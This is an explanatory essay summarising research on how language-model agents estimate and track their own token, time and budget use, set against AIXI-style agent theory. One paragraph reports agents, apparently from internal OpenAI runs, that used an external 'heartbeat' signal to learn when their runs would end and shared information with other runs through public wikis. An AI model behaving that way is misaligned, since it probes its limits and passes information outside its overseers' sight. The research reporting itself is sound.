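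Most language-model agents have no battery, so tokens are the resource they are most likely to run out of. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on 500 real software problems. Each model could inspect the code and run commands before estimating. The researchers compared these estimates with the number of tokens the same models used when they tried to solve the problems.

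The correlation between the models' estimates and the actual values was never higher than 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to make the prediction as to do the task. For GPT-5.2, the prediction took less than 6% as many tokens as the task.

One reason for the low guesses may be that an agent rereads its context at every step. Suppose that it opens a 10,000-token file early in a job and then takes 50 more steps. The file adds 500,000 tokens to the total, because the model reads it again each time. In general, if the first part of a run adds $g$ tokens to the context and the rest of the run takes $n$ steps, the later steps use an extra

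$$n \times g$$

tokens. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read, but in Bai and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was still the largest part of the bill.

Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ by as much as a factor of 30, because a small early difference can lead the agent to take different steps afterward. So a poor forecast doesn't by itself show that the agent lacked knowledge it could have had.

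In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical program on records of finished runs to predict token use for six models. At the start of a software task, the program's average error for GPT-5.4 was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the model's own forecast. During the run, as evidence accumulated, the program's error in predicting the remaining use fell to 80,000 tokens, while the model's was 126,000. The model was also overconfident. The ranges it gave before the run were supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for the program's ranges.

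So the early part of a run contained information that the model wasn't using well. But the program had the advantage of having learned from many completed runs, while the model had no such records of its own. The delivery robot in the earlier example also had no records before its first trips.

In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues told five models what resources they had already used, so a lack of that information could not explain poor estimates of what they still needed. At each step of a recorded run, they asked the model to give a range for the resources it still needed or to say that it could not finish the task. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software problems and a simulated warehouse with budgets of money, time and space. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs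 that were going to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Although these warnings came late, stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgements. After training on examples, its accuracy in telling feasible tasks from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had this ability. Its estimated ranges for the resources still needed to finish a task improved much less. Even after further training, these ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

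### Keeping track of time

Models tend to err in the opposite direction when they forecast time, overestimating how long a task will take them. Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times too long, often because they predicted minutes for work that took seconds. They may have been repeating what their training text says about how long such tasks take people.

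GPT-5 also seemed to judge how long a task would take by how hard it sounded. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, it correctly picked the slower one only twice.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 222 longer tasks, ranging from quiz questions to research projects. The models were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For each task, the researchers asked for a forecast and then timed the agent in a separate run without a time limit. In other runs, they asked the agent to work for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours.

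| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error when forecasting | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error when working for a set time | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the set time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

(An error of 2 times means that the figure was half or double what it should have been.)

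Astra could follow a schedule well and still not predict how long a task would take. An agent that can check a clock doesn't need a forecast to know when to stop, and every agent in the study could check the time.

Fable's mistakes are closest to what the theory of dualistic agents predicts. It often did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then counted time from that moment. In one run, the researchers asked it to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Like AIXI, it behaved as though no time had passed before its first action, but unlike AIXI, it could have checked the clock sooner.

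The runtime made some difference too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that small changes to the surrounding program can change how an agent behaves. On a smaller set of tasks, the share of Astra's runs that ended on time fell from 61% to 27% when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran it in Anthropic's runtime instead of OpenAI's. A slower connection may have caused part of this drop. Fable did badly in both runtimes, so most of the gap between the two models came from the models themselves.

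An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. AIXItl has no such action, so it can't keep cool in Soares's Heating Up game. Sleeping was often a reasonable choice for Astra, since extra time rarely improved the result. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each model got the same score with the shortest time as with the longest, which was usually 16 times as long.

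Another experiment tested whether the agents could sense time without clues in their context. The researchers took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long it had taken. With its usual transcript, Sol was typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The missing clues may not explain the whole change, because this version of the transcript also left out the models' hidden reasoning, and most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short quiz questions. Still, it's hard to see how a model with an internal clock could have done so badly.

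Some agents may try to learn things about their limits that nobody has told them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents apparently from internal OpenAI runs. These agents reportedly used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end, and shared information with other runs through public wikis.

### Questions that have no answer

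Agents can also waste computation on problems that no amount of thinking will solve. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this by removing a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. One problem asked how many metres James runs in a week without giving all the figures needed to work it out. The best response is to point out the missing information and stop.

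The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The figures below are average lengths in tokens.

| Model | Type | Complete problems | Number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
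| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 4,780 | Under 1% |

The reasoning models wrote two to three times as much when the problem had no answer, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were much less likely than GPT-4o to say it had none. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the value of $a$ and gave it no other information, it thought for several minutes and answered 2.

These models often noticed early that a number was missing but didn't act on it. They doubted themselves, reread the question and tried to guess what the user had meant. Once it is clear that a number is missing, more arithmetic can't improve the answer, so further computation has negative value. Fan and colleagues blame training that doesn't do enough to encourage efficient thinking.

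All of these models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that they still have a milder form of the problem. On 100 software tasks that had solutions but that all eight of their models failed, the models kept searching and generally used more tokens than on 230 tasks that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

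Late-2026 models can also use up their whole token allowance without producing an answer. In October 2026, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 very hard Sudoku puzzles, with a limit of 100,000 tokens each. The model solved 27, but on 14 it reached the limit and returned nothing. The puzzles have solutions, so continuing to think was not obviously a mistake. A model that knew its limit could still have saved enough tokens to write down its best attempt, though a nearly complete Sudoku grid earns no credit.

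### Showing the agent what is left

If agents waste resources because they don't know how much they have left, showing them the remaining budget should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. After each tool call, the runtime showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and how many it had left.

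With a limit of 100 uses of each tool, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. The gains were modest but appeared for all three models and on all three sets of questions.

Without the display, agents' main problem was stopping too soon. With a limit of 30 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 13.8 searches per question. Raising the limit to 100 increased this only to 14.2, because the agent had no information about its remaining budget and stopped when it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. An agent that can't see its budget may therefore use too little of it as well as too much.

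Liu and colleagues also report that the display lets an agent reach similar accuracy for less money. With a limit of 10 uses, an agent that could see its budget got 12.8% of the questions right at an average cost of 6.8 cents. Without the display, the agent needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents. When the limit was 10 in both cases, the display raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% and the average cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

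The runtime also advised the agent at the start on how to search with a large or small budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much the numbers would have helped on their own. Other evidence suggests that information is often not enough. Lin and colleagues' models were too optimistic even though they could see what they had spent, and Fable ran late with a clock available. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an earlier test, TicToc, in which agents had to decide whether their information was out of date. The agents kept making mistakes even when every message had a timestamp.

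Training the agent to use the display may work better. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the budget part of the world that the agent observes. If the agent has $b_t$ left at step $t$ and its action costs $c_t$, then the next observation includes the exact remainder,

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t.$$

During training, the budget varies between attempts, so the agent has to learn how to behave with both large and small budgets. Without further training, this behaviour carried over to budgets the agent had never seen and to new kinds of task. This is the same fix as giving the delivery robot a battery gauge and letting it practise with different amounts of charge.

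### How far this tests the theory

The formal arguments about AIXI concern facts that an agent can't represent, however much it learns. Language-model agents rarely fail for this reason. A line of text was enough to correct Waites's agent and to keep the robot away from the stairs, and training taught Qwen2.5-7B to recognise impossible tasks. Fable and the reasoning models had the information they needed but used it badly, which is a fault of training that the theory doesn't cover.

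A language model also differs from AIXI in that, during its early training, it learns to predict whole documents, including what the people in them do next. When it runs as an agent, it reads its own earlier commands alongside their results. In this respect it resembles joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions. Nobody has proved that a language model makes good use of this ability when it plans.

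An experiment based on the radioactive room would test the theory more directly. Suppose a runtime silently replaced half of an agent's commands in one folder with harmful ones, and recorded the commands the runtime ran. An AIXI would keep returning to the folder, as it would to the room. A language model could read the same record, notice that its work in that folder kept going wrong, and do the job somewhere else. If it did so without any hint from the experimenters, it would have learned about a fault in its own outputs from experience.
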